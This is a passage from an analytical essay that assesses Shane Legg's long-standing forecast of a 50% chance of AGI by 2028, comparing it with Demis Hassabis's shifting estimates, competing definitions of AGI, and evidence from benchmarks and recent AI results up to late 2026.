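Of the items on his list, deep belief networks have the best claim to be its ancestor. Researchers trained them one layer at a time on unlabeled data, then adjusted the whole network for a particular task. The layer-by-layer method fell out of use in the early 2010s, but the larger idea came back with the GPT ("generative pre-trained transformer") models, which also learn first from raw data and specialize afterwards.

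It would be generous to say that a substitute had arrived by the end of 2019. GPT-2 handled nothing but text and lost track of what it was writing after a page or so. In *Shane Legg (DeepMind Founder)*, from October 2023, Patel asked about the gaps in language models. Legg compared their weights to the synapses of the cortex and their context window, the text they can attend to at one time, to working memory. He said they lacked anything like the hippocampus, which lets people learn a specific fact quickly and still remember it the next day. He thought fixing this would take a change of architecture, though he saw no big obstacle. By his own comparison, the substitute had arrived by 2023, perhaps three years later than he had guessed.

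Hassabis still sees the same gap. He told 20VC that nobody has quite worked out how to add new learning to a model that took months to train, and he suggested copying how the sleeping brain replays the day's memories. Legg's 2009 list of the brain's useful features included many refinements of reward learning but no fast memory for particular events.

### The "proto-AGI" due by 2019

Legg expected a "proto-AGI" within eight years of December 2011. He meant a single system with basic vision, hearing, movement and language, nearly all of it learned rather than programmed in. It would also solve a range of simple problems, including some that were new to it.

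By December 2019, researchers had trained separate systems to do versions of every item on the list. GPT-2 wrote text, phones transcribed speech, and a robot hand at OpenAI had turned the faces of a Rubik's Cube. MultiModel, which Google researchers trained in 2017 on speech recognition, image labeling and translation, was probably the closest to a combined system, but it couldn't move anything. Legg had predicted a single system that could do everything on the list, so his prediction failed.

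DeepMind's Gato came much closer in May 2022. It was a single transformer, trained on 604 tasks, that used the same weights to play Atari games, caption images, hold simple conversations and stack blocks with a real robot arm. It arrived nearly two and a half years late and still could not process audio. It generally needed further examples before it could do tasks outside its training, so it only weakly met Legg's condition about new problems.

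In the forecast's defense, someone could plausibly have built Gato in 2019 with enough effort. It had about 1.2 billion adjustable parameters, fewer than GPT-2, so neither the hardware nor the architecture was out of reach. But Legg predicted that he would see such a system, which also required someone to choose to build it, and he was helping to run one of the few labs that could have. A forecast about AGI runs the same risk, because labs focus on work that brings results and money. In 2023 Patel asked why Gato had made so much less of an impression than ChatGPT, and Legg answered that it was early days for such systems.

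The milestone was late by about 30% of the time Legg had allowed. If AGI were delayed in the same proportion, his average date of 2028 would become roughly 2033. One late milestone is weak evidence for such a correction, but it was the only intermediate step for which he gave a clear deadline and a description.

### Prediction as the core of intelligence

Language models learn by predicting the next word, and Legg told Patel that this was "very aligned with" his 2008 doctoral thesis. The thesis built on the work of his supervisor, Marcus Hutter, who had designed a theoretical agent called AIXI. In *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Hutter (2012) credits Legg with the philosophical grounding of the theory behind AIXI and with a formal measure of intelligence based on that theory.

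AIXI starts from a method of prediction called Solomonoff induction, which considers every computer program that would have printed the data seen so far. It gives a program that is n bits long a weight of 2^−n, so each extra bit halves the weight. It then predicts what comes next by adding up the weights of the programs that print each possible continuation. After 010101, a short program that repeats "01" forever outweighs the longer ones that print those six digits and then switch to something else, so the method predicts a 0. No computer can do this exactly, because there is no general way to tell what every program will eventually print. AIXI adds a goal to the predictor. It searches possible sequences of actions and picks the one with the highest expected reward.

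Legg's measure scores an agent in every computable environment and adds up the results:

intelligence of agent π = Σ 2^−K(μ) × V(π, μ)

V(π, μ) is the reward that agent π can expect in environment μ, and K(μ) is the length of the shortest program that describes that environment, so simple environments count for more. In 2023 Legg conceded that these weights are partly arbitrary, because a program's length depends on the machine that runs it and no choice of machine is uniquely right. He now prefers to measure AI systems against human intelligence in a world like ours.

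The connection to language models is compression. A model that gives the right next word a probability p can store that word in about −log₂ p bits, or one bit if p is a half and three if p is an eighth. Developers train language models to minimize the average number of bits per word, which amounts to training them to compress text. Patel pointed out that the thesis had suggested testing intelligence by compression and by filling in missing words. Legg thought that a fantastically good predictor solves a large part of the problem, and that getting from there to a powerful general agent is "just sort of another step", adding search and a reward signal.

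This counts in his favor, since anyone can check the thesis's date, but it gives the forecast only limited support. AIXI assumes unlimited computing power, so the theory doesn't show which practical method will predict well or when someone will find it. The theory also covers sequences of every kind and gave no particular reason to expect that a machine would learn so much from internet text.

In December 2009, Legg sketched an AGI with a generative model in place of the cortex and reinforcement learning on top. This is AIXI's division between prediction and reward, described in terms of the brain. He did not propose training on internet text then either, but developers now train systems in the same order, first on prediction and then on reward. Because the sketch predates these systems, its match with them counts for more than anything Legg said about his reasoning after ChatGPT appeared.

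Legg told Patel that computing power, data and algorithms reinforce one another. A better algorithm makes chips and data more valuable, which attracts investment in both, and that investment makes the next algorithm more rewarding to find. This describes the rise of the AI clusters far better than extrapolating from LINPACK scores does. Legg also said that developers had just reached the stage he had foreseen for the 2020s, when training data outgrow a human lifetime's experience. Patel put the data at trillions of word fragments. This stage arrived on time, but Legg's later account is the only evidence that it was part of the original forecast.

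### Can a hardware trend date AGI?

Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on the dangers of advanced AI, thinks this whole style of forecasting is broken. In his view the date of AGI depends on three things: how much computing power is available, how much people know about building minds, and how much computing power an AGI needs at a given level of knowledge. In symbols, AGI becomes possible in the first year t for which

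C(t) ≥ R(K(t))

where C is the available computing power, K is knowledge and R is the requirement. A forecaster can plot C and extend the line. K is much harder to measure, and about R people know almost nothing. Yudkowsky argues that ignorance of any one of the three is enough to sink the forecast.

Yudkowsky's example is Hans Moravec, a roboticist who in 1988 estimated from the workings of the retina that the brain does about 10^13 operations per second. Moravec expected supercomputers to reach that speed, and AI to reach human level, by about 2010. By November 2009 the fastest supercomputer ran at more than 100 times Moravec's figure for the brain, but there was no AGI. Yudkowsky also argues that a good enough design might need fewer operations than the brain uses.

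The objection has less force against Legg than against Moravec, because Legg named no speed that an AGI would need and said the main question was algorithms. But this leaves very little support for his date. If computing power was no longer the obstacle, a graph of computing power couldn't show when the remaining obstacle would be overcome. The date then rested on a guess that machine learning would replace the cortex within ten years.

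If he did rely on an unstated estimate of the requirement, R, his date would be sensitive to small changes in it. At the growth rate he forecast for the 2010s, computing power rises tenfold about every four years, so an error of a factor of 1,000 in R moves the date by twelve years. His 90% interval of 18 years covers only about four and a half factors of ten in R, even assuming no uncertainty about algorithms. For this reason too, Carl Shulman's complaint that the interval was too narrow looks reasonable.

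The best reply comes from Branwen, who began as a skeptic. In *Dwarkesh Patel Interview*, Branwen recalls reading Moravec and Kurzweil in the mid-2000s and finding it ludicrous that a fast enough computer would produce the right algorithm, because algorithms seemed to need deep insight. Then neural networks began winning image-recognition contests, and over the following years Branwen saw results improve as models, datasets and the number of graphics cards grew together. GPT-3 was the crucial test because it was over 100 times the size of GPT-2. If scale didn't matter, its results should have been dull. They weren't, and Branwen concluded that "Legg and Moravec and Kurzweil were right".

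Branwen's explanation is that researchers find algorithms largely by trial and error. A lab with more computing power can run more trials, though this is hard to see in published papers, which present the outcome as the product of insight. If that is correct, K in the formula depends on C, and a forecaster can also learn something about algorithms by extending the hardware trend. Hassabis's remark that the cloud is his researchers' workbench fits this account.

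So the reply repairs only one of the two gaps that Yudkowsky found. GPT-3 showed that more computing power increases ability, but not how much is needed to reach AGI. Moravec, Legg and Kurzweil used roughly the same theory to arrive at 2010, 2025 and 2029 respectively (Kurzweil's date was for a machine that passes the Turing test). Moravec's date was badly wrong. A theory whose supporters' dates span nineteen years can make the 2020s look more likely than the 2090s, but it is little help in choosing between 2028 and 2035.

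Branwen also remembers Legg's forecast as more accurate than it was. In the interview, he describes Legg's posts as predicting a first generalist system around 2019, human-like agents around 2025 and AGI by 2030. Legg actually gave 2025 as the single most likely year for human-level AI itself.

### If the date is right by a different route

If AGI arrives in 2029, Legg will have been about right on the date. He expected supercomputers to reach 10^20 64-bit floating-point operations per second, and deep belief networks or related networks to play the role of the cortex. Whether AGI's arrival in 2029 would vindicate his reasoning depends on which of these expectations his date relied on.

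Legg's forecast depended on his belief that cheap computing power would lead people to general learning methods able to use it, and that this would happen in the 2010s and 2020s. It did not depend on LINPACK or deep belief networks. He claimed that one of several lines of research would succeed, and that claim isn't refuted if the successful method came from one of those lines but was new to him. Most AI researchers at the time disagreed with him about computing power and learning methods, and Legg was right. He deserves more credit for that than for predicting any particular year.

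Legg's hardware forecast is harder to judge because two departures from it offset each other. Growth on the benchmark he plotted fell to 31% a year after 2020, when he needed about 58% even with the slowdown he assumed. Over the same period, companies spent heavily on AI chips, and *Trends in AI Supercomputers* found that the leading AI machines got 2.5 times faster every year from 2019 to 2025. Without that spending, computing power would have grown more slowly than he projected. The feedback loop he described in 2023 would explain the spending, but in 2009 he wrote only about the trend in computing power.

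Because the trend depends on spending, it could stop in the forecast's remaining years if the spending does. Epoch AI finds that the record for the largest AI data center has doubled every seven months since August 2024. If that continued from Colossus 2 until the end of 2029, at the current cost per unit of computing power, the largest site would cost nearly $1.9 trillion. Cheaper chips will lower that figure, but hardly enough to make it safe to assume the pace will continue. Legg's hardware argument has held up so far partly because investors were willing to pay for the hardware, and it gives little reason to expect them to keep paying at the same rate until AGI arrives.

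## What would count as AGI, and how close AI systems are in late 2026

Under Legg's current definition, AGI had not arrived by early December 2026. The best AI systems could do nearly any short task that most people find easy, though not every time, and in April Hassabis said they were still poor at learning anything new after training. Yet in November one of them helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which had been unproven since 1859. How close these systems are to AGI depends on the definition, and Legg and Hassabis have used several between them.

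| Definition or test | Date | What a system has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Universal intelligence (Legg and Hutter) | 2007 | Earn reward in as many environments as possible, with no pass mark |
| "Roughly human level AGI" (Legg) | 2009 | Not stated |
| Minimal AGI (Legg) | 2023, named by 2025 | The cognitive things people can typically do |
| Full AGI (Legg) | 2025 | Everything human cognition can achieve, including exceptional feats |
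| "All the cognitive capabilities the human mind has" (Hassabis) | 2026, and by his account always | Everything the human mind can do |
| Einstein test (Hassabis) | 2026 | Work out general relativity from what people knew in 1911 |

### What "roughly human level" meant

In *Tick, tock, tick, tock… BING*, Legg predicted "roughly human level AGI" without saying what would qualify. He later explained the lack of a definition to the mathematician Hannah Fry in the podcast episode *The Arrival of AGI with Shane Legg (co-founder of DeepMind)* (2025). He had suggested the term to Ben Goertzel, who was planning a book, as the name of a field of research. People online soon began treating AGI as a machine and asking when it would arrive, which required a definition. Legg said "perhaps it was a mistake" not to supply one.

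Goertzel's book describes AGI systems as having some understanding and control of themselves, solving varied and complex problems, and learning to solve new ones "that they didn't know about at the time of their creation" (quoted in Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, 2026). The description doesn't specify a level of skill, so it doesn't settle what "roughly human" meant. But it does include learning, so nobody can fairly accuse Legg or Hassabis of adding that requirement later to put off AGI's arrival.

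Legg did not define AGI in his 2009 forecast, so anyone judging it has to choose a definition afterwards, when they can already see which one would make the forecast come true.

### A formula without a pass mark

Legg did have a definition of intelligence by then. In *Universal Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter (2007) reviewed dozens of informal definitions and summarized them as an agent's "ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". An environment is anything that receives actions and returns observations and rewards. In one of their examples, a player guesses how many of two tossed coins will land heads and wins a dollar for each correct guess. With fair coins, the player should always guess one. A more intelligent player also notices when the coins are biased and changes the guess.

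Legg and Hutter's formula takes a weighted sum of an agent's expected rewards over every environment that a computer could simulate. It caps the reward in each environment at 1 and halves the environment's weight for each extra bit in the shortest program that describes it. An environment that takes 5 bits to describe has a weight of 1/32, and one that takes 8 bits has a weight of 1/256. The weights favor agents that try simple explanations first, as people do when they continue 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10.

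The trouble is that a program's length depends on the language. A game about lists takes few bits in a language built for lists, and a logic puzzle takes few bits in a language built for logic. Suppose that the test has only these two environments, and that the suitable language describes each in 5 bits and the other language in 8. With invented rewards, the scores come out like this:

| | Reward in list game | Reward in logic puzzle | Score using the list language | Score using the logic language |
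|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.029 | 0.007 |
| Agent B | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.020 | 0.033 |

Agent A is more intelligent in the list language and much less intelligent in the logic language, though neither agent has changed. Legg and Hutter pointed out that switching languages adds at most a fixed number of bits, which they expected to be small. But ten bits can change a weight by a factor of about a thousand.

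No computer can always find the shortest program, either. Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, avoided this problem by generating random programs in a tiny language, running each one as an environment and averaging the rewards an agent earned. This let them rank simple learning programs. They also discussed which language to use, and wrote that a complex language should resemble the structure of the real world.

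By 2023 Legg had taken that idea further and used human intelligence to fix the free choice in the formula. He told Patel that people know human intelligence is possible and have seen how much it can change the world. He therefore had a technical reason for moving to a human standard, and he was already thinking along those lines in 2011, long before he could tell which standard would suit his forecast. The formula could not have served as the forecast's target anyway, because it puts agents on a continuous scale and Legg and Hutter marked no point on it as human level.

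### Typical people and Einstein

Legg told Patel that an AGI is a machine that can do the sorts of cognitive things people can typically do. By December 2025 he was calling this minimal AGI and distinguishing it from full AGI, which would cover everything human cognition can achieve, such as inventing a new theory in physics or composing a great symphony. He put superintelligence above both, though he said every definition of it he had come up with had serious problems.

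Legg chose typical people as the standard because a system could meet a lower one while failing at things we expect of almost anyone. A much higher standard would exclude many people, who plainly do have general intelligence. Fry asked him about a rival proposal that an AGI should be able to turn $100,000 into a million dollars. Legg answered that many people would struggle with this, and that a trading program might manage it but be useless for anything else.

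Burnell and colleagues, who include Legg, proposed a way to measure AI systems against people. They divide cognition into ten faculties, such as perception, memory, reasoning and social cognition. Testers would give the same tasks to an AI system and to a representative sample of adults who had finished secondary school. A system that beats the median person in all ten faculties would probably do well in many real situations, and one in the 99th percentile in all ten would match almost anyone in the sample at anything.

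The median profile looks like minimal AGI, but it is a stricter test than Legg's reasoning calls for. If the ten faculties were unrelated, only one person in 1,024 would be above the median in all of them. Human abilities tend to go together, so the real share is higher, but it must still be less than half. Most people would therefore fail this version of the test, an outcome Legg wanted to avoid.

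Hassabis defined AGI to 20VC as "all the cognitive capabilities the human mind has". This could mean every kind of human ability at an ordinary level, or everything that any person has ever done. His other remarks point to the harder meaning. heise online's *Google DeepMind CEO* quotes him as adding "And I mean all", and reports that he wants to see a new Einstein, Picasso or Mozart. In *FIRESIDE CHAT* (2026), the Indian Institute of Science's transcript of his February appearance there, he says his definition has never changed and calls it a "quite high bar".

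At the same event he proposed training a system only on knowledge from before 1911 and testing whether it could come up with general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. *被谷歌下架的哈萨比斯，对AGI改口了* (程, 2026) describes another version, in which the knowledge stops at 1901 and the system has to produce Einstein's 1905 papers.

The Einstein test requires the hardest single feat of any bar in the table, but it is a poor definition of AGI. A system might derive general relativity and still be unable to plan a holiday. Legg made the same objection to the trading program. The training cutoff also matters a lot. By 1911 Einstein had published the idea that gravity and acceleration are locally equivalent, and had used it to predict that the sun bends starlight, so a system with a 1911 cutoff might start with his best clue. It might also fail only because too little text survives from before 1911 to train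 it as well as today's models. Full AGI is the strictest complete definition, and it is the same bar as Hassabis's "all" if he means the word in its harder sense.

### Did the forecast move to an easier bar?

Legg now applies his 2028 forecast to minimal AGI, the easier of his two levels. The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI"* reports that he expects full AGI three to six years after minimal AGI. If his forecast originally referred to full AGI, his expected date for full AGI would now be several years later.

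Legg probably did not change the target. "Roughly human level" describes an ordinary person much better than it describes Einstein, and he gave Patel the same definition two years before he told Fry about the two levels. But he didn't spell out a definition we can check until 2023, when language models were already doing many of the things on any list of typical human abilities. His blog post didn't define the term, so it can't rule out that the models influenced his definition.

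The larger discrepancy is between the two founders. If minimal AGI arrives in 2028 and Legg is right about the gap, full AGI will arrive between 2031 and 2034. Hassabis's five-year window ends in April 2031. He is applying DeepMind's date to full AGI, the harder target, which is unlikely by then on Legg's figures. Both founders can therefore call the forecast on track while expecting different kinds of AGI.

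### Legg's two-stage test

Legg described to Fry how he would check for minimal AGI. Testers would first give the system perhaps thousands of tasks on which they know how well people typically do. If it fell short on any, it would not be an AGI. If it passed them all, a team would spend a month or two, perhaps longer, looking for an ordinary cognitive task that it fails. The team could look inside the system and try whatever it liked. If the team found nothing, Legg would say that for most practical purposes AGI had arrived.

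The search matters because a fixed set of tests covers only what its designers thought of, and developers can train for it. Legg had proposed much the same thing to Patel, and he accepted that a machine might still have a weakness nobody had found. A pass is therefore stronger evidence if the team searched hard. A developer's competitors would probably search better than its own staff.

Taken literally, the first stage is too strict. If the battery has 5,000 tasks and a system gets each one right 99.9% of the time, it will make about five mistakes, and its chance of a perfect run is less than 1%. A careful person would do no better. The testers need to allow some mistakes of the kind people also make, and Legg did not say how many. He did say that a minimal AGI would no longer fail in ways that would surprise us in a person, which is sensible but leaves a lot to judgment.

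### Humanity's First Exam

In November 2026 Google researchers released a benchmark that resembles Legg's search for failures (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026, *Humanity's First Exam*). They started with the silly mistakes that people post on social media whenever a new model comes out, then wrote new questions of the same kinds. In May and June 2026 they filtered these, keeping only questions that at least one of five models got wrong at least once in four tries. Each question also had to be easy to explain, solvable without expertise and absurd for a leading model to miss. One question shows some coffee mugs and asks how many of those in front have no steam rising from them. Another shows a neon sign and asks for the color of the third letter in each word.

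The finished exam has 544 prompts. They form 136 families of four, each with an original question and three variations that change details such as the wording, objects or layout (Faisal, 2026, *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*). Kelly and colleagues tested 18 models. On a single try, the top five answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly. When they had to be right consistently across repeated tries and variations, they scored between 80.5% and 92.4%, with an average of 85.8%. Faisal names GPT-6.2 Astra as the best.

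Random errors would explain most of the drop from about 97% to 86% if the consistency score requires four correct answers from a family, as its symbol, pass^4, suggests. A model that gets each answer right 97% of the time, and errs at random, will get four in a row right only about 89% of the time. A model that couldn't do certain tasks would fail some families every time, but each of the top five got at least one answer right in every family.

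About 73% of the wrong answers came from errors in visual perception, where extra reasoning time helped much less than it did on text. Legg had complained to Fry about the same weakness a year earlier. He said models could recognize a car but were unreliable at judging which of two cars was bigger when one was farther away, or at counting the lines that met at a point in a diagram.

These models fail Legg's test if any failure on an easy question counts. But a bored adult who had to count mugs in hundreds of pictures would also get some wrong, so the fair comparison is with people who answer the same families of questions under the same conditions. The researchers chose questions that some model had already missed, which makes the models look worse than they are in everyday use. That isn't a flaw for Legg's purposes, because the team in his test is supposed to look for failures. After months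 of looking, Kelly and colleagues found many easy questions that the best models sometimes miss, but apparently no family of questions that those models always miss.

The search for tasks that leading models fail is still going on. *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability* (Rojas, 2026) reports a three-week public contest with $50,000 in prizes for finding them. Legg's team would have more time and could look inside the system. The contest also covers a much wider range of models than Legg had in mind, and the cheaper ones do far worse. The least consistent of the 18 models had a gap of 80 percentage points between getting one answer right in a family of questions and being consistently right.

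### Learning, memory and planning

Hassabis told 20VC in April that AI systems still lack four abilities: continual learning, better memory, long-term planning and consistency. Humanity's First Exam provides evidence only on consistency, because each of its questions takes a single turn. The best models have little left to improve in consistency, except in vision. There is much less evidence on the other three abilities.

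Hassabis says today's AI has a "goldfish brain", according to heise online. A model can look something up on the internet, but doing so does not change its knowledge.

Legg gave Fry the example of a new employee, who isn't expected to know everything on the first day but is expected to improve. He suggested storing new information in something like the brain's memory for events, then gradually training it into the underlying model.

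Developers can partly get around the problem by letting a model keep notes and search them later. Whether this counts as learning depends on what testers are evaluating. Burnell and colleagues think they should judge the whole system, including its built-in tools, because the parts are hard to separate. By that standard, a model that stores and retrieves notes well enough might qualify. But notes alone probably aren't enough to match Legg's new employee, since a firm would soon let go of an accountant who had written down all its rules but still had to look each one up in month six.

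A direct test of learning would be easy to design. Testers could invent a card game, teach it to a system and some people on the same day, let them all play for a few weeks, and compare how much they improved. But Burnell and colleagues reported in March 2026 that the available tests of learning had large gaps, as did those of attention, social cognition and metacognition (a system's knowledge of its own thinking). They were working with academics to fill these gaps.

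*A Definition of AGI* sets the bar for AGI at the abilities of a well-educated adult and scores AI systems in ten areas, using tests that psychologists developed for people. GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, scored 57%, with long-term memory storage as a critical weakness. Those totals are out of date, but the weakness seems to have persisted, since Hassabis was still complaining about it in April 2026.

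Planning is harder to judge because Hassabis means plans that reach many years into the future, and a direct test would take just as long. Ordinary people save for a house or train for a profession, so minimal AGI should include some planning of this kind. But many people do it badly, so a system could match a typical person without being good at it.

Continual learning is therefore the main reason to think that minimal AGI has not arrived. Nearly everyone can do it, and most jobs depend on it. But the case is weaker than it should be, because it relies heavily on what Legg and Hassabis have said about systems that have since improved, and a single release could make their list out of date.

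### Exceptional feats before ordinary ones

On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which concerns how the prime numbers are distributed. He found it with Claude, the company's AI. The proof was written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, and Lean's community certified it the next day. VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026) counts it among several results from ten days that month, and notes that people still set the agenda, supply the first strategies and have to interpret the results. Kelly and colleagues mention the proof in their opening paragraph, just before describing how models fail at things people find routine.

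Legg had placed such feats in full AGI, which he expected three to six years after the ordinary abilities. He did expect some unevenness, and told Fry that systems would reach professional level "and beyond" in areas like coding and mathematics while the remaining gaps were closing. But a proof that had eluded the best mathematicians for 167 years came while the models were still miscounting mugs, and it goes well past professional level.

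This makes the Riemann proof weak evidence that minimal AGI is near. In mathematics, a computer can check whether each step is right, so an AI system can try an enormous number of ideas and keep the ones that work. There is no comparable check for whether a system has settled into a new job. The proof shows that AI can solve extremely hard problems where good checking is available, but it gives little evidence about when someone will solve continual learning.

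It matters more for what happens afterwards. Legg's gap of three to six years between minimal and full AGI makes sense if researchers first build something like an ordinary person and then have to discover what makes an exceptional one. If learning on the job is the last missing ability, the first minimal AGI will already be a world-class mathematician. Full AGI could then follow in much less than three years, or arrive at almost the same time. The gap may remain in fields where no computer can check the work, such as music or choosing which scientific questions to ask.

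Hassabis's bar is less affected. According to heise online, he had said that solving an equation or a conjecture would not be enough, and that AI would have to come up with groundbreaking conjectures of its own. Alpöge and Claude proved a conjecture that Bernhard Riemann had posed. Hassabis made his statement months before the proof, so he can't have raised the bar in response. VentureBeat's list also includes a candidate framework for a quantum theory of gravity, which would be much closer to what Einstein did if physicists find that it holds up.

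The reversed order also weakens the link between AGI and the consequences people expect from it. Legg told Fry that matching typical people "doesn't necessarily revolutionize the world", since a typical person won't come up with a replacement for quantum theory. A system that fails his test can already change how mathematicians work. So minimal AGI could arrive later than Legg forecast even if AI becomes as important in the 2020s as he expected.

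### Claims that AGI is already here

Greg Brockman ended OpenAI's September briefing on GPT-6 Astra with the words "Welcome to the AGI era", but his other remarks were more guarded. *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* (Siegler, 2026) quotes a report from The New Stack in which Brockman calls AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing" and says it is "not unreasonable to feel that we are now in the AGI era". Asked if this amounted to a formal declaration by the company, Brockman answered that the term no longer had any contractual effect, as it once had in OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft. He called it a "mission concept or spiritual concept".

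Slashdot's *'Welcome to the AGI Era,' OpenAI Says As GPT-6 Astra Debuts* (2026) quotes Greg Brockman as saying of AGI's arrival, "I think it might be about this model." Some headlines dropped his hedges, including Constantin's (2026) *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived*. Siegler thinks Brockman was using AGI as a marketing term. That seems about right, because no test could show that it is unreasonable to feel that the AGI era has begun.

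OpenAI's leaders don't agree on the date either. A Medley of Potpourri's *artificial general intelligence* (2026) quotes its chief executive, Sam Altman, as saying by December 2025 that "we built AGIs" and that the moment "kinda went whooshing by". If he was right, AGI arrived at least nine months before Astra. Jensen Huang also said that AGI had arrived, but he then said there was zero chance that thousands of AI agents could build a company like Nvidia on their own, according to 程. His claim that AGI had arrived is compatible with minimal AGI, since typical people can't build Nvidia either, but he doesn't seem to have meant AGI by Hassabis's standard.

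Skeptics' denials that AGI has arrived are almost no evidence either way, though someone who believes Brockman can point to Legg's 2009 prediction that skeptics would deny its arrival. They would also deny it if AGI had not arrived. Suppose the chance of hearing prominent denials is 95% if Astra is an AGI and 100% if it isn't. On hearing them, someone who started out undecided should lower their probability that Astra is an AGI from 50% to about 49%, a slight shift against Brockman's claim.

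The remark is still a useful warning to look at the skeptics' reasons. Legg himself became a skeptic about Astra. He had a motive to call it AGI, since AGI's arrival in 2026 would have made his forecast look very good, and a motive not to, since a competitor would have built it first. He did not invent his definition to exclude Astra, because it was nearly three years older than the model. OpenAI could answer him on his own terms by giving an outside team full access to Astra for two months and challenging them to find an ordinary task that it can't do.

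## How Legg's and Hassabis's forecasts have changed since 2011

In 2011, Legg told a LessWrong contributor that AGI had even odds of arriving by 2028, and he gave the same estimate in 2023 and 2025. Hassabis's public estimates have changed more. They extended well into the 2030s until 2025, stayed near 2030 for about a year, and moved up to 2028 or 2029 by October 2026. He told Stebbings in April 2026 that his view had "not really" changed, although his public estimates had.

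### Legg's even odds

| When | What Legg said | Calendar date | What has to arrive |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2011, LessWrong | 50% chance | By 2028 | Human-level machine intelligence |
| 2023, TIME | He had not changed his mind | By 2028 | AI that can do practically any cognitive task a human can |
| October 2023, Patel | 50% chance | By the end of 2028 | A machine that does what people can typically do |
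| December 2025, DeepMind's podcast | 50% chance, perhaps in about two years | By 2028, perhaps around the end of 2027 | Minimal AGI |

The two interviews from 2023 are the most informative because Legg kept his forecast the same after ChatGPT came out in November 2022, while many researchers, including Hinton and Bengio, were moving theirs earlier in response to much the same news.

It is less obvious that Legg should have kept his estimate of a 50% chance of AGI by 2028. In 2011 he also gave AGI a 10% chance of arriving by 2018. Once 2018 had passed without it, his original forecast implied only about a 44% chance by 2028 (40/90). To stay at 50%, he needed evidence that made AGI by 2028 more likely. He certainly had some, but it would be quite a coincidence if the whole rise of deep learning had raised the probability by just the six percentage points needed. Legg may have worked out a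 fresh estimate each time he was asked, but the record fits just as well with his repeating a number he had become known for.

Legg told Patel that all the remaining problems looked solvable with some years of research. When Patel asked what would most likely have gone wrong if AGI had not arrived by 2029, Legg said he didn't know, which leaves people no way to notice early that the forecast is failing.

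In the meantime, Legg expected the existing models to mature, make fewer things up and keep better track of current events. They would also handle images and video as well as text, which he thought people would remember as the next landmark. Mostly he foresaw "loads of great applications". AI in late 2026 has gone well past that description, most obviously in mathematics. But the gap in memory was still open when he spoke to Hannah Fry two years after making these predictions. The first surprise supports an earlier date for AGI and the second a later one, which may partly explain why his 50% forecast did not change.

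Legg's forecast may finally have changed. The news aggregator Digg attributes two posts of November 25, 2026 to him, one giving a chance of over 50% that AGI arrives before 2028 and the other giving 65%. An aggregator is weak evidence for so recent a change, and the figures are hard to interpret without knowing which definition of AGI he had in mind. If the figures are accurate, Legg has become more confident, and his deadline is now a year earlier than the one he described to Patel.

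Even so, Legg can fairly claim to have been consistent about the date and the probability. He kept the same date for at least fourteen years, through a long period when most of his field thought it absurd and a short one when many people thought it too cautious. The claim doesn't extend to his definition of AGI, which he spelled out only in 2023.

### Which end of 2028

"By 2028" can mean before 2028 begins or before it ends. The difference hardly mattered for a forecast made in 2011, but as of December 5, 2026, the first meaning leaves just under 13 months and the second just under 25.

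In 2023, Legg more or less confirmed that his deadline is the end of 2028 when he joked to Patel about missing it. He said the world would get to 2029 and someone would say, "Shane, you were wrong," and he would reply, "Come on, I said 50% chance."

His later remarks support the earlier reading. The Decoder reports that in December 2025 he thought minimal AGI could arrive in roughly two years, which is around the end of 2027. "Roughly" could easily cover a difference of several months, so he wasn't necessarily contradicting himself.

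The monthly chance of AGI needed to meet the forecast depends on whether it means the start or the end of 2028. If the chance is the same in every remaining month, even odds by the start of 2028 require about 5% a month, and even odds by the end of that year require a little under 3%. The 65% that Digg attributes to Legg would require nearly 8% a month, starting now.

The end of 2028 is the fairer deadline for Legg's 2023 forecast, because he indicated it himself before anyone could know which reading would suit him. Declaring him wrong on January 1, 2028 would hold him to a stricter date. If AGI arrives in mid-2029, his supporters can't claim both that it came "around 2028, as predicted" and that he was precise.

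### Whether Legg acted on the date

Legg's use of this forecast in job interviews suggests that he believed it, since it would otherwise be an odd way to recruit. He said to TIME that he often told applicants how soon AGI might arrive and how dangerous it could be, to "see how they react to it". Many found it "completely bonkers". Lila Ibrahim, DeepMind's chief operating officer, said that her conversations with Legg left her worried about her children's future.

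Legg also tried to hire people to work on AGI safety long before it was a career. He told Patel that DeepMind made its first such hire in about 2013, and that the person would only do it part-time because he feared that dropping his other research would hurt his prospects. By 2023, Legg had started an internal AGI community with about 600 members, around a quarter of DeepMind's staff.

In the TIME profile, Legg also estimated a 70% chance that by 2028 he and others would have solved the problem of making powerful AI behave as intended. This is alarming alongside his 50% chance of AGI by the same year. If the two were independent, there would be a 15% chance (0.5 × 0.3) that AGI arrives by 2028 with the safety problem unsolved. The chance is lower if progress on one tends to come with progress on the other. In the worst case, it is 30%. Legg called the safety problem "doable" and kept building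 AI. Critics of the industry will find that hard to forgive, but it isn't evidence that he doubted his AGI date.

The questions Legg asked applicants and the safety researchers he hired show that he sincerely expected AGI in his working life, but not that he expected it in 2028. Someone who expected it in 2040 would have asked the same questions and hired the same people.

Legg says that in the interviews he was looking for people who were comfortable thinking about things beyond the current state of the art. A company that selects for this will also fill up with people who find early AGI plausible. So if much of DeepMind's staff agrees with its founders about the date, that adds little to what the founders said. Legg admitted to the same selection bias in 2009, and here it applies to a whole company.

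### Hassabis's dates

| When and where | What Hassabis said | In calendar years | Strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022, DeepMind's podcast | "the next decade or two" | By 2032 to 2042 | Loose |
| May 2023, Wall Street Journal festival | A few years, maybe within a decade | By 2033 | "Could" |
| Early 2024, Dwarkesh Podcast | Within the next decade | By 2034 | Would not be surprised |
| March 2025, press briefing in London | Five to ten years | 2030 to 2035 | Expected |
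| January 2026, Davos | By the end of the decade | By about 2030 | 50% |
| April 2026, 20VC | Within five years | By April 2031 | "A very good chance" |
| May 2026, Stanford | 2030, plus or minus a year | 2029 to 2031 | "Maybe" |
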